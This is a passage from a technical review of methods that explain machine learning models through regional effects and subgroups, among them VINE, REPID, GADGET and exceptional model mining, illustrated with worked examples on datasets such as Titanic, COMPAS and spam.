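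Suppose that in the artificial case the slope of x1 is +3 only when x2 and x3 are both above 0, and −3 otherwise. Clustering by slope perfectly identifies the quarter of instances whose curves rise. A tree with a single split can't express two conditions, so its best rule is either "x2 above 0" or "x3 above 0", which are equally good. Either rule includes the whole cluster and just as many instances whose curves fall.

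VINE would label a line with a slope of +3 "x3 above 0", although the average slope in that region is zero. Half of the instances in the region have a true slope of −3, and for them the PD curve, with a slope of −1.5, would have been a much better guide than the regional line.

VINE displays the accuracy of each rule, but this can be misleading too. The rule above classifies 75% of the instances correctly, but a rule that matched no instances would do equally well. Precision, the share of matching instances that belong to the cluster, is only 50% and gives a better warning. A simple remedy would be to redraw each curve using the instances that satisfy the rule. Here the redrawn curve would be flat, and the reader would see that the rule had failed.

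The same gap arises whenever someone describes clusters that have already been formed. *Explaining Black-Box Clustering Pipelines With Cluster-Explorer* (2024) scores such descriptions on coverage, separation error and conciseness, which are roughly how much of the cluster the rule includes, how many outsiders it lets in and how short it is. These goals conflict. Adding "and x2 above 0" to the rule above would remove every outsider but make the rule longer. VINE can't make this trade because it uses only a single split.

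*Counterfactual Explanations for k-means and Gaussian Clustering* (2025) distinguishes indirect methods, which cluster first and then fit a tree to the result, from direct methods, which build the tree and the clusters together. VINE is indirect, while REPID is direct because it searches for the rules that make the curves within each side of a split most alike. In a direct method, the region is defined as the set of instances that satisfy the rule, so the rule describes the region exactly.

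### REPID's criticism, and a defence of clustering

Herbinger and colleagues object that VINE's results depend on the number of clusters, which is hard to choose. They also object that fitting a separate tree to each cluster produces overlapping rules that are difficult to interpret. They illustrate the problem with 500 simulated instances and a random forest. In the rule that generated the data, the slope of x2 takes four values:

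| | x1 above 0 | x1 at most 0 |
|---|---|---|
| x3 = 0 | 16 | 8 |
| x3 = 1 | 0 | −8 |

When the number of clusters was set to two, VINE divided the curves sensibly by x3, the feature that interacts most with x2. When it was set to five, merging reduced the clusters to three, two of which still contained curves of clearly different shapes.

The merging step may well be the cause, because it compares only the rules, not the curves. Suppose that clustering isolates the curves with a slope of 16 and those with a slope of 0. For each cluster, a single split on x1 is as good as one on x3. If both trees choose x1, both clusters receive the rule "x1 above 0". VINE then merges them even though one set of curves is steep and the other flat, so using more clusters can produce worse groups.

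The objection to overlap is weaker, since it applies only when the goal is a partition rather than a set of exceptions to a general rule. Clustering requires choosing the number of clusters, but splitting methods also require a choice, since they need a rule for when to stop.

Clustering also has an advantage over splitting because it assumes nothing about the form of the region. Suppose that the slope of x1 is +3 when x2 and x3 have the same sign and −3 when their signs differ. Cutting the data at x2 = 0 leaves equal numbers of rising and falling curves on each side, and so does cutting at x3 = 0. Neither split helps on its own, so a method that evaluates one split at a time may stop there. Clustering separates the two kinds of curve immediately. VINE's single-split trees couldn't describe the result, but the analyst would at least know that two groups existed and could look for a better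 description.

### Clustering attributions instead of curves

VINE clusters the instances separately for each feature, so a model with 11 features has 11 groupings. Another approach produces a single grouping that covers all the features. It clusters instances by their attributions, which are scores for how much each feature contributed to the prediction. The scores can be Shapley values, or they can come from LIME, a popular alternative that takes them from a simple linear model fitted around each instance.

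Chan, Yuan and colleagues (2020) developed *SUBPLEX*, an interactive tool for this, during a year-long collaboration with a retail finance company. SUBPLEX first compresses the attributions with principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces many columns of numbers with the few combinations that vary most. It then applies k-means, which repeatedly assigns each instance to the nearest of k cluster centres and moves the centres until the groups stop changing. The running time of k-means grows in proportion to the number of instances rather than to its square. On a credit-scoring table with 6,600 applicants, clustering and plotting took about three seconds.

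PCA is included because most attributions are close to zero, and the noise in hundreds of unimportant columns can outweigh the few that matter. To test this, Chan and colleagues created 10,000 instances in which one feature determined the class for half of the data and a second feature for the other half. They computed attributions with LIME and added between 1,000 and 10,000 columns of random noise. The noise made k-means far worse at recovering the two halves without PCA, but not with it, and PCA also made the clustering much faster. However, the noise was unstructured, which is the easiest kind for PCA to remove.

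In the credit-scoring example, a domain expert used SUBPLEX to examine a neural network that accepted or rejected applicants. The expert removed one cluster that had no large attributions, and the remaining applicants formed five groups. Recent credit inquiries and late payments mattered most in one group, the age of the applicant's accounts in another, and an external risk estimate in a third. The last two groups depended on whether the applicant had a record of delinquency.

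The expert later added meaningless random features and retrained the network. The network gave these features little weight for groups with a clear rationale, but relied on them more for groups without one. This difference helps identify where the model is fragile, and an average over all applicants could easily have hidden it. It also suggests that removing the cluster without large attributions was unwise, since decisions about such applicants may need the most scrutiny.

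SUBPLEX offers no rules for its clusters. It describes each cluster by its average attributions, so the expert learns what mattered for a group but not which kinds of applicant belong to it. The evidence that people benefit from the tool is also thin. Chan and colleagues interviewed five data scientists, who came up with plausible worries about overfitting and leaked data but were mostly sceptical of the map of instances. One asked what its space meant. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one dataset and ran no quantitative study.

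### Similar attributions are not similar responses

Attributions also group instances by something different from the shape of a curve. The artificial case shows this with three instances:

| x1 | x3 | Slope of x1 | Shapley value of x1 | Shapley value of x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | +3 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | +3 | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | −3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The instances in the top two rows lie on the same rising line, but their Shapley values are 2.1 apart. The instances in the top and bottom rows respond to x1 in opposite ways, but their Shapley values are only 1 apart, so a clustering algorithm would be more likely to group this pair than the top two.

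An attribution depends on the instance's own feature values and includes the main effects. K-means would therefore divide the attributions into high and low groups even for an additive model, which applies the same feature effects to every instance. A cluster of attributions contains instances that received similar predictions for similar reasons, which is not evidence that the model departs from its overall behaviour.

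That can be worth knowing in its own right, as Lin and Fukuyama (2025) argue in *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot*. They simulated 1,500 instances with ten features and three classes. Instances tended to belong to one class if x1 and x2 were both positive, to another if both were negative, and to the third if the signs differed. The raw data showed no clusters, but the Shapley values of a boosted-tree model formed four. Two of these belonged to the class with differing signs, one with positive x1 and negative x2 and the other with the reverse. A method that evaluates one split at a time can miss this kind of pattern.

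It is less clear how much such clusters reflect the data and how much they reflect the type of model. Lin and Fukuyama (2026), in *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, repeated the simulation with a decision tree, boosted trees and a neural network, and the same four main clusters appeared each time. On records of patients with and without Alzheimer's disease, the three models were about equally accurate (91% to 93%), but their clusters differed. The decision tree's clusters followed its leaves. The boosted trees gave many subgroups within each diagnosis, while the neural network gave a continuous progression from mild impairment to Alzheimer's. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the network could use only the 737 patients, out of 2,422, whose records were complete.

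Two of the boosted-tree subgroups differ in which cognitive test influenced the prediction more, and Lin and Fukuyama suggest that they might benefit from different treatments. This seems premature, because the subgroups are not clearly separated in the neural network's attributions, and a difference in which test a model relies on may not reflect a difference in the disease. Lin and Fukuyama also caution that UMAP, the technique they use to plot the clusters in two dimensions, tends to show more clusters than there are.

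The number of clusters is as hard to choose here as it is in VINE. *Explainable Machine Learning for Broadband Adoption Disparities* (2026) applies k-means to the Shapley values of 20,000 census tracts. The silhouette score, which compares each instance's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the next nearest one and has a maximum of 1, was 0.40 for two clusters and 0.35 for three. The study still uses three, because two only separated rural tracts from the rest. It calls this choice pragmatic and reports that the three groups depend on the clustering method. Where attributions form a continuum, gradual membership may describe them better than hard borders. *Clustered Calibration* (2025) uses clusters of Shapley values to correct predicted probabilities, and gives each instance a share in every cluster according to its distance from the cluster's centre.

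Clustering slopes for all features at once would combine SUBPLEX's single grouping with VINE's focus on responses. Craig, Huang and Panigrahi (2026) come close to this in *Interpretable AI with local distillation*. They fit a separate linear model for each instance, guided by a complex model, and cluster the coefficients. To check whether the groups are stable, they add a little random noise to the fitting procedure and repeat it. In data on cars, cylinder count helps predict fuel economy among the least efficient cars but not among the most efficient. A single linear model for all cars does not use cylinder count.

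These linear models make the predictions themselves, so they don't strictly explain the complex model. Each one gives most weight to training instances for which the complex model predicts a similar outcome, so two instances with the same predicted outcome get nearly the same linear model, even if the complex model reached that outcome in different ways. This method would therefore struggle to separate the two routes to one class in Lin and Fukuyama's simulation.

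## Splitting the feature space to remove interactions

VINE forms its clusters before it looks for rules to describe them, so the rules may fit badly. REPID avoids this by searching for the rules directly. It repeats the search within each side of a split, which produces a decision tree, and the groups at the ends of its branches are the regions. GADGET, a later method from the REPID team and others, finds regions for several features at once.

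### How REPID grows its tree

Herbinger and colleagues modelled REPID on CART, a standard algorithm from 1984 for growing decision trees. CART looks for splits that make the outcomes on each side similar. REPID looks for splits that make the centred ICE curves similar, and it does this for one plotted feature at a time:

1. Compute the centred ICE curve of the plotted feature for every instance.
2. For every other feature and every possible threshold, divide the instances into those at or below the threshold and those above it.
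3. Calculate the heterogeneity H of the curves on each side and add the two figures.
4. Keep the split with the smallest sum.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 within each side until a stopping rule applies.

If a feature is categorical, REPID tries every way of dividing the categories into two sets. The number of possible divisions grows from 511 for ten categories to more than half a million for twenty.

REPID splits repeatedly, so a region's rule can have several conditions, which VINE's rules can't. VINE failed when the slope of x1 was +3 only if x2 and x3 were both above 0, and −3 otherwise. REPID would begin by splitting on x2 or x3, which are equally good. If it splits on x3, all the curves on the lower side fall, so that side needs no further split. On the upper side, a split on x2 separates the rising curves from the falling ones. These three regions describe the model exactly.

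### Scoring the interactions

REPID also measures how much each split achieves:

importance of a split = (H of the region − H of its two parts) / H of all the data

Adding up the scores of all splits on a feature shows how strongly that feature interacts with the plotted one. The total over all splits in the tree is the share of the heterogeneity that the tree has removed.

In the simulated example that Herbinger and colleagues used against VINE, the slope of x2 is 16, 8, 0 or −8, depending on whether x1 is above 0 and whether x3 is 0 or 1. Each slope applies to about a quarter of the instances. Heterogeneity is proportional to the variance of the slopes, which is 80. Splitting on x3 puts 16 and 8 on one side and 0 and −8 on the other, with a variance of 16 on each side. Splitting on x1 would pair 16 with 0 and 8 with −8, with a variance of 64 on each side. So x3 is the better choice, and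 it removes 80% of the heterogeneity. Splitting both sides on x1 then removes the remaining 20%.

REPID saw only a random forest trained on 500 noisy instances, but its scores came close to these figures.

| | True rule | REPID on the forest |
|---|---|---|
| Removed by splits on x3 | 80% | 83.5% |
| Removed by splits on x1 | 20% | 14% |
| Left over | 0% | 2.5% |

The data also included three features that didn't influence the outcome, and REPID didn't split on any of them. The small differences between the columns aren't necessarily errors, because REPID describes the forest, which may have learned the weaker interaction less fully.

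The scores are harder to interpret when the effect of one interacting feature depends on another. In the case where the slope of x1 is +3 only if x2 and x3 are both above 0, x2 and x3 play identical roles, but whichever one REPID splits on second scores twice as high as the other. The variance of the slopes is 6.75 before any split. The first split lowers it to 4.5 on average, removing a third of the heterogeneity, and the second split removes the remaining two thirds.

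### Age and survival on the Titanic

In an example with real data, Herbinger and colleagues trained a random forest to predict which of 891 Titanic passengers survived, and used REPID to explain the effect of age. On average, the predicted chance of survival falls until age 20 and then levels off. They limited REPID to three splits in a row, with at least 30 passengers in each region.

Age interacted most with sex (0.28), followed by passenger class (0.17), fare (0.13) and port of embarkation (0.06). For men in the middle and lower classes, the predicted chance of survival drops steeply between infancy and about 20 or 30. Women in the upper or middle class, or with expensive tickets, have a high predicted chance at any age, rising slightly up to 30. For lower-class women with cheap tickets, it falls with age. The average curve is therefore wrong for the better-off women and understates how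 much being a child helped boys.

These scores add up to 0.64, so more than a third of the heterogeneity remains. The scores for class and fare also aren't a reliable ranking of the two features. Expensive tickets were mostly in the higher classes, so splitting the data by one feature also partly splits it by the other. Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that correlations among the features available for splitting may affect REPID.

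### GADGET: one partition for several features

REPID grows a separate tree for each plotted feature, usually with different regions, so a reader interested in ten features has to learn ten partitions. GADGET (generalized additive decomposition of global effects) looks for a single partition that suits all of them. Herbinger and colleagues submitted the GADGET paper to the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in May 2023, and the journal published a revised version in December 2024.

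The analyst specifies two sets of features, which can overlap or be identical:

- **S** contains the features whose effects the analyst wants to explain.
- **Z** contains the features on which GADGET may split.

For each feature z in Z and each threshold t, GADGET then calculates

I(t, z) = Σ [Hj(left side) + Hj(right side)], summed over the features j in S

GADGET chooses the split with the smallest total and repeats the search on each side. REPID is the special case in which S contains one feature, Z contains all the others, and the effects are centred ICE curves. GADGET also works with the slopes used to compute ALE curves, Shapley values, and any other effect that satisfies the local decomposability axiom.

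Herbinger and colleagues applied GADGET to the neural network from the artificial case, in which the slope of x1 is +3 or −3 depending on the sign of x3. They put all three features in both sets and used PD. GADGET split once, at x3 = −0.003, and removed 99% of the total heterogeneity. Because hardly any interaction remains, one can write the network's prediction in each region as a constant plus one term per feature:

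constant + 2.93·x1 + 1.07·x3, if x3 is above −0.003

constant − 2.90·x1 + 1.05·x3, otherwise

The true slopes are 3, −3 and 1, so these two lines are a good summary of the network.

A shared partition can need many more regions than separate ones. Suppose the slope of x1 depends on the sign of x2, and the slope of x3 on the sign of x4. REPID needs only two regions for x1 and two for x3, while GADGET needs four, one for each combination of signs. With ten such pairs, GADGET would need 1,024. A shared partition is therefore most useful when the same few features account for most of the interactions.

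When GADGET uses PD and splits on a feature that is in both S and Z, part of any reported reduction in heterogeneity may come from shortening that feature's curves. If one cuts the artificial data at x1 = 0, for example, each side still contains equal numbers of rising and falling lines, with slopes of +3 and −3. But the lines are now half as long, so they lie closer together after centring, and the mean squared deviation falls from 3 to ¾. GADGET's sum also includes only half as many grid values per instance, so the cut would appear to remove seven eighths of the heterogeneity of x1, although the instances respond no more alike than before. GADGET would still choose the cut at x3 = 0 in this example, because that cut removes all the heterogeneity.

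### What changes with ALE and Shapley values

Shapley values computed on all the data still assign half of x1's effect to x3 after the split at x3 = 0, so a plot of them in the two regions has slopes of about ±1.5. Recalculating them within each region gives the correct slopes of about ±3 but takes considerable computation.

Recalculation also affects whether GADGET finds further splits. Herbinger and colleagues simulated 1,000 instances in which the slope of x1 took five values from −5 to 4. The correct tree splits on x3, then on x4 on one side and x5 on the other, and finally on x2 in one branch. They repeated the experiment 30 times with boosted trees and with a random forest. GADGET always split on x3 first, but didn't always make further splits.

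| Effect | Runs with the correct splits on x4 and x5 (boosted trees) | Median number of regions (boosted trees) | Median number of regions (random forest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD | 90% | 5 | 5 |
| ALE | 93% | 7 | 9 |
| Shapley, recalculated | 87% | 5 | 5 |
| Shapley, not recalculated | 10% | 2 | 2 |

Without recalculating Shapley values within each region, GADGET usually stopped after one split, because these values give little weight to interactions among three or four features. After recalculation, the feature that defines a region no longer contributes to the interaction there, so an interaction among three features becomes one between two. ALE found the right splits but tended to add unnecessary ones.

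ALE also has trouble with jumps. A neural network approximates the jump at x3 = 0 with a very steep slope. When GADGET splits there, steep slopes remain on both sides of the cut and look like remaining heterogeneity. GADGET therefore checks whether the slopes near a cut vary at least twice as much as the others in the region. If they do, it replaces them with random draws that resemble the others. This works for a smoothed jump, but it would also hide a real interaction concentrated near the cut.

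### Does enough splitting remove every interaction?

Herbinger and colleagues prove that if Z contains every feature that interacts with a feature in S, then enough splits will reduce the heterogeneity of each feature in S to zero in every region. However, this can require so many splits that the theorem is useless.

The artificial case needs only one split because the interaction is a step, with one slope below the threshold and another above it. A product such as x1·x2 instead makes the slope change continuously. In the worked example f = x1 + x2 + x3 + x1·x2, the slope of x1 is 1 + x2, so any region with a range of x2 values also has a range of slopes.

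If x2 is spread evenly over a region, splitting the region to halve the range of x2 divides the average heterogeneity of x1 by four. This is because that heterogeneity is a third of the variance of x2 within the region, and the variance of a feature spread evenly over a range of width w is w²/12.

| Number of regions | Step interaction (artificial case) | Product x1·x2 | Share of the product's heterogeneity left |
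|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1/9 | 100% |
| 2 | 0 | 1/36 | 25% |
| 4 | 0 | 1/144 | 6% |
| 8 | 0 | 1/576 | 1.6% |

If the interaction is a single product, four regions would be enough for most people. But if the slope of x1 is a sum of five independent, equally important features, halving the range of each takes 32 regions and still leaves 25% of the heterogeneity.

For a product, the heterogeneity never reaches zero as long as x2 varies within a region. The theorem holds for a real table because the number of rows is finite, so splitting can continue until each region contains a single instance, or several with the same values of the features in Z. A single instance has one curve, which is its own average, so the heterogeneity is zero. This is true of any model, and the result is just a complete set of local explanations.

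The proof also assumes that splitting continues as long as necessary. When the slope of x1 depends on whether x2 and x3 have the same sign, two levels of splits would remove all the heterogeneity. But REPID stops when a split brings no improvement, so if the slope follows this rule exactly, REPID might never reach the second level.

The theorem therefore guarantees that a partition without interactions exists, but not that it is small enough to be worth interpreting. Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that one rarely wants to run the algorithm to the end, and that it works best when the interactions are not too local and the instances fall into groups that respond similarly.

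### When to stop

GADGET offers four stopping rules, which analysts can combine:

- **Depth.** Stop after a given number of splits in a row. Herbinger and colleagues recommend 3 to 6, which allows between 8 and 64 regions.
- **Size.** Don't create regions with fewer than a given number of instances.
- **Relative improvement.** Split a region only if this removes at least γ times as much heterogeneity as the split that created the region. The recommended γ is between 0.1 and 0.25.
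- **Total reduction.** Stop once the tree has removed a given share of the heterogeneity.

The γ rule can be sensitive to small changes in γ. For the product x1·x2, splitting the range of x2 in half removes 75% of the heterogeneity of x1. Each of the two regions then has half of the instances and a quarter of the original variance, so the next split in either of them removes one eighth as much. The same ratio applies at every later level. If γ is 0.15, splitting stops after the first split, with 25% of the heterogeneity left, but if γ is 0.1, the rule never stops it. Both values are within the recommended range. Herbinger and colleagues warn that a low γ may fail to stop the splitting when interactions are smooth.

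The rule can also stop too early when the interactions are steps. In REPID's example with four slopes, the split on x3 scored 0.835, and the two splits on x1 scored 0.074 and 0.066. Both are less than a tenth of 0.835, so even a γ of 0.1 would have left the tree with two regions and missed the interaction with x1. This is partly because γ compares a split of one region with the split of a region about twice as large, so an equally useful split scores only about half as much.

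A target for the total reduction is easier to interpret because it directly sets how much disagreement the analyst will accept. For the product x1·x2, a target of 90% gives four regions. The analyst still has to check how large the initial heterogeneity was, since removing 90% of a negligible amount makes little difference.

### Defendants' risk scores

COMPAS is a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica collected COMPAS scores for violent reoffending, and Herbinger and colleagues trained a support vector machine to predict whether a defendant's score was high or low. They used 3,373 African-American and Caucasian defendants and five features: age, number of prior crimes, severity of the charge, ethnicity and gender. On average, the predicted risk fell with age and rose steeply with the number of prior crimes, up to ten. It was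 slightly higher for African-American defendants than for Caucasian ones, and for women than for men.

PINT, a screening procedure based on shuffled outcomes, selected all five features, so all five went into both S and Z. GADGET split first at an age of about 32 and then between four and five prior crimes, which produced four regions and removed 86% of the heterogeneity. Some of this reduction is probably due to shortened curves, since GADGET split on two of the features it was explaining. Using Shapley values instead of PD gave the same first split and an 87% reduction, but put the threshold for prior crimes between two and three.

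The predicted risk is high for most defendants aged around 20. It falls quickly with age among those with few prior crimes and is low by 32, but it declines slowly among those with more. Ethnicity and gender make the most difference in two regions, one of older defendants with many prior crimes and the other of younger defendants with few. Herbinger and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned a bias that particularly affects these groups.

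The regions could also differ because the predictions are probabilities. In the other two regions they tend to be very high or very low, which leaves little room for any feature to change them. Suppose ethnicity adds 0.5 to everyone's log-odds, the logarithm of the probability divided by its complement. This raises a probability of 50% to 62%, but one of 95% only to 97%. A model in which ethnicity had the same effect on everyone's log-odds could therefore produce the same pattern of regions. The disparity would still be largest for the defendants in the middle, but it wouldn't show that the model had learned a special rule about them.

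The support vector machine also only imitates COMPAS, using five features. Herbinger and colleagues point out that the results don't support conclusions about COMPAS itself.

### Bike rentals and spam

For the bike data, Herbinger and colleagues trained a random forest on ten features. They used ALE because several features, such as season and temperature, are correlated. PINT selected only the hour and whether the day is a working day. With these two features in S and Z, GADGET split once, separating working days from other days, and removed 88% of the heterogeneity. Part of this reduction is automatic, because the working-day feature no longer varies within each region and so has no heterogeneity left there.

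Herbinger and colleagues then added temperature to both sets, because people who know about bike rentals might expect it to matter. GADGET again split on working days, and then split the working days by temperature. This lowered the heterogeneity of the hour by a further 15%, but the heterogeneity of temperature fell by only 3% in total. They conclude that interactions can be asymmetric. MCML presents the temperature split as a refinement of the weekday pattern, without mentioning that PINT had not selected temperature.

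The conclusion about asymmetry doesn't follow, because ALE measures the heterogeneity of temperature by comparing instances at nearly the same temperature. Splitting the data by temperature keeps those instances together, so it can hardly change the result. The same happens with x1·x2, which is symmetric. Splitting the range of x2 in half lowers the ALE heterogeneity of x1 from 1/3 to 1/12 but leaves that of x2 at 1/3. Finding out whether the hour changes the effect of temperature would require splitting on the hour.

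The spam data, a test with more features, describe 4,601 emails by 57 features, most of them the frequencies of particular words and characters. A random forest classified 95.2% of the emails correctly. Herbinger and colleagues ranked the features by heterogeneity and dropped the 27 that had little. PINT then reduced the remaining 30 to 12. GADGET produced five regions for these 12 features and removed 67% of their heterogeneity.

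The first split was on the frequency of dollar signs. Among emails with many dollar signs, the word "edu" strongly influenced the prediction. The model classified most emails with few dollar signs and no long runs of capital letters as legitimate, but the words "remove" and "credit" made these emails more likely to be classified as spam.

Herbinger and colleagues describe this as reducing the number of plots from 57 to 12. But each of the 12 contains five curves, so there are 60 to read, and a third of the heterogeneity remains. The filtering does help by showing where a global curve is good enough.

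### Regional RHALE: the same search at lower cost

The methods described so far become slow when the table is large or the model predicts slowly. Gkolemis and colleagues address this with regional RHALE, which combines GADGET's search with the slopes and variable intervals of RHALE. Like REPID, it explains one feature at a time and splits on the others.

An instance's slope depends only on the model and the instance's own values, so it does not change with the region. Regional RHALE calculates each slope once and regroups the slopes for every candidate split, without evaluating the model again. In principle, one can reuse ICE curves in the same way, so Regional RHALE saves time mainly because slopes take much less computation than ICE curves.

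For a 20-layer network and a table with 20 features and 10,000 instances, regional RHALE would take 4 to 5 minutes to cover all the features, compared with about 20 minutes for ALE and an hour or more for PD. Gkolemis and colleagues also varied the number of instances from 1,000 to 100,000, using 20 features and a five-layer network. Regional RHALE was more than twice as fast as ALE and ten times as fast as PD. On large tables, it saved 20 minutes over ALE and two hours over PD. These figures are consistent with run times of about 13 minutes for regional RHALE, 33 minutes for ALE and a little over two hours for PD.

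On the bike data, with a neural network as the model, it found the familiar split between working and non-working days.

The speed therefore helps with neural networks, but not with the Titanic, bike and spam examples, which use random forests that RHALE can't handle. Someone with a random forest and a large dataset could instead run REPID or GADGET on a random sample of the rows, but might miss small regions.

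### Trees that split for other reasons

A tree can split the data by almost any criterion, and the aim isn't always to remove interactions. Herbinger and colleagues mention a method by Molnar and colleagues that looks for regions in which the features are less correlated. For example, height and age are strongly correlated across people of all ages but nearly unrelated among adults. A PD curve for height drawn only from adults would not require predictions for six-foot children. Such regions make the curves more realistic, but a feature may still affect predictions differently for instances in the same region.

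Scholbeck and colleagues instead look for regions in which the effects are close to linear, so that a single slope can describe each effect within a region. If the curve of x1 is v² for every instance, REPID would not split the data, because all the curves are the same. A tree built to find near-linear regions would split at x1 = 0, where the curve turns from falling to rising. The effect of x1 would then be negative in one region and positive in the other, even though the model contains no interaction.

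## Searching for subgroups on which the model is exceptional

A partition must assign every instance to a region, including the many on which the model does nothing unusual. Subgroup discovery instead searches the subsets that a short rule can describe, ranks them by how far they deviate from the data as a whole, and returns the top few, leaving the global explanation in place for all other instances.

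Subgroup discovery dates from the mid-1990s and was originally used to describe data, not models. *Subgroup Discovery* (Atzmueller, 2005) gives the typical finding that smokers with a positive family history have a significantly higher risk of coronary heart disease. To apply the technique to a model, one replaces the disease with an aspect of the model's behaviour, such as its errors or the influence of a feature.

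### Weighing deviation against size

A subgroup search needs a target, a description language and a quality measure. The target is a number or a yes-or-no value for each instance. The description language defines which rules can describe a subgroup, and these rules are usually conditions on single features joined by "and". The quality measure gives each subgroup a score.

Deviation alone makes a poor score because very small subgroups deviate easily. Atzmueller's later review (2015), also called *Subgroup Discovery*, describes a common family of measures that also reward size:

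q = n^a · (m − m0)

Here n is the size of the subgroup, m is the average of the target within it, and m0 is the average over all instances. The analyst chooses a value for a between 0, which ignores size, and 1, which gives it full weight.

The first section described a variant of the artificial case in which the slope of x1 is +3 if x3 is above 0.8, and −3 otherwise. If the target is the slope, its average is −2.4. The table gives the scores of four subgroups, with n as a share of the data.

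| Subgroup | Share of data | Mean slope | Deviation (a = 0) | Score with a = 0.5 | Score with a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x3 above 0.9 | 5% | 3 | 5.4 | 1.21 | 0.27 |
| x3 above 0.8 | 10% | 3 | 5.4 | 1.71 | 0.54 |
| x3 above 0.5 | 25% | −0.6 | 1.8 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| x3 at most 0.8 | 90% | −3 | −0.6 | −0.57 | −0.54 |

With a = 0, any part of the exception scores as high as the whole. With a = 0.5 or 1, the correct threshold of 0.8 scores highest. But if an analyst ignores the sign to find deviations in either direction, then with a = 1 the nine tenths of the data that follow the rule get the same score as the exception. This happens with every subgroup and its complement, because their deviations cancel when weighted by size. With a smaller a, the smaller side scores higher, which suits a search for exceptions.

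In *Exceptional Model Mining*, Duivesteijn (2013) finds it counter-intuitive to multiply a subgroup's score by a factor that is largest for the entire dataset. One alternative is to multiply by the entropy of the split between the subgroup and the rest, which is 1 bit for an even split and zero if either side is empty. Entropy doesn't distinguish the exception from the rule either, since a subgroup with 10% of the data and one with 90% both get 0.47 bits. Another option is to score a subgroup as 1 minus the p-value of a statistical test.

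### Beam search and exhaustive search

The number of possible rules grows quickly. Ten features with five values each give about 60 million rules, or 16,175 if a rule can have at most three conditions.

Duivesteijn uses beam search, which starts with single-condition rules, keeps the best few and adds a condition to each. If it keeps ten rules at each level, it scores 50 rules at the first level, at most 450 at the second and at most 400 at the third. For numeric features, Duivesteijn recalculates possible thresholds within each subgroup, so later conditions can be finer than the first.

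Like the splitting methods, beam search can miss interactions that no single condition reveals, such as a slope of x1 that depends on whether x2 and x3 have the same sign. A search that keeps ten rules at each level may still retain a condition on x2 or x3 by luck.

An exhaustive search would find this pattern, and Atzmueller points out that pruning often makes such a search fast enough. One kind of pruning uses an upper limit on the score that a rule could reach with further conditions. Suppose the target is whether the model made an error, the overall error rate is 10%, and a subgroup of 200 instances contains 40 errors. With a = 1 its score is 200 · (0.2 − 0.1) = 20. The best possible subset would contain only the 40 errors, for a score of 40 · (1 − 0.1) = 36. If the search has already found enough subgroups that score above 36, it can skip every extension of this rule without changing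 the result.

### Near-copies in the ranking

Small changes to a good rule usually give another good rule, so the top of the ranking often consists of many versions of the same subgroup. In Ma's example, the average influence of age is 0.50 over all the data, 0.78 for people over 40 and 0.80 for men over 40. Men over 40 deviate strongly from the whole, but barely more than people over 40 do. Ma therefore compares each subgroup with the highest average among its more general versions, which reduces the deviation of men over 40 from 0.30 to 0.02.

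This doesn't help when two rules use different features but select nearly the same instances. *Using Constraints to Discover Sparse and Alternative Subgroup Descriptions* (2024) deliberately searches for such alternatives. Seeing both rules at least gives the reader a reason not to assume that the features in the first one are responsible.

Subgroups can overlap somewhat in a search for exceptions. Duivesteijn regards this as a real difference from decision trees such as CART. If two unusual phenomena have similar effects on the outcome, a tree can put both in the same leaf and still predict well, whereas the search should report them separately.

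### Exceptional model mining

Exceptional model mining extends the search from a single target to the relationship between several. For each subgroup, it fits a simple statistical model to the targets, such as a correlation or a regression line, and compares the result with the same model fitted elsewhere in the data. This statistical model is separate from the machine learning model under study. Atzmueller also mentions Bayesian networks, which represent dependencies among many variables.

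One could use this method to look for regional effects by making x1 and the prediction the two targets. In the original artificial case, the regression line of the prediction on x1 is flat over all the data but has a slope of 3 where x3 is above 0. The method would find that region without ICE curves or impossible instances. However, a regression on x1 alone also picks up the effects of features correlated with x1, so a subgroup could stand out only because the features are correlated differently there.

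Whether a subgroup is exceptional can depend on what it is compared with. Duivesteijn constructs six data points for which the overall regression line has a slope of −1, while a subgroup and its complement each have a slope of 1. The subgroup is exceptional compared with the whole but not compared with its complement. Duivesteijn prefers comparing with the whole because the aim is to find departures from the norm, while comparing with the complement looks for a division into two contrasting parts. In this example, though, the norm is a slope that neither part has. Comparing with the whole also requires less computation, since 1,000 subgroups need 1,001 fitted models instead of 2,000.

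### Mining attributions

Ma applies subgroup discovery to the influence of one feature on each prediction. LIME or KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model, first gives every instance a score for that feature. A beam search then looks for rules of up to three conditions that define subgroups with unusually high scores.

To test whether the search recovers a known exception, Ma took nine attributes from a table of German loan applicants and added a random yes-or-no attribute called "Artificial", plus ten more as noise. A logistic regression on the original attributes gave sex a coefficient of 0.4. Ma then made two copies of this model, changing that coefficient to 0.8 in the copy for applicants with Artificial = 1 and to 0.1 in the copy for everyone else. The search should therefore report Artificial = 1 as the subgroup in which sex matters most.

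It did. The average influence of sex was 0.065 overall, and these were the five best subgroups:

| Subgroup | Applicants | Mean influence of sex | Ma's score | Score with a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial = 1 | 516 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.034 |
| Housing = 1 | 713 | 0.079 | 0.009 | 0.012 |
| Housing = 1 and Artificial = 1 | 362 | 0.138 | 0.009 | 0.015 |
| Duration at least 36 | 170 | 0.107 | 0.007 | 0.017 |
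| Duration at least 36 and Artificial = 1 | 95 | 0.176 | 0.006 | 0.019 |

The last column is a recalculation. Ma states that a was 0.5, but the published scores fit a = 1, with size measured as a share of the data. The planted subgroup comes first with either value, but the order of the other four reverses, so the lower rankings in such a list depend partly on the choice of a.

The test is also easy, because the planted condition covers half of the data and multiplies the coefficient by eight. The subgroups for housing and loan duration were not planted, and they may appear only because probabilities near 50% change more easily, a possibility that also arose with GADGET's COMPAS regions.

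Ma also applied the method to census incomes, Amazon reviews and diamond prices, with models that included neural networks and boosted trees. In the income study, a three-layer neural network predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Nobody knows the true exceptions in such data, so these case studies can show that the subgroups are plausible but not that the search found the right ones.

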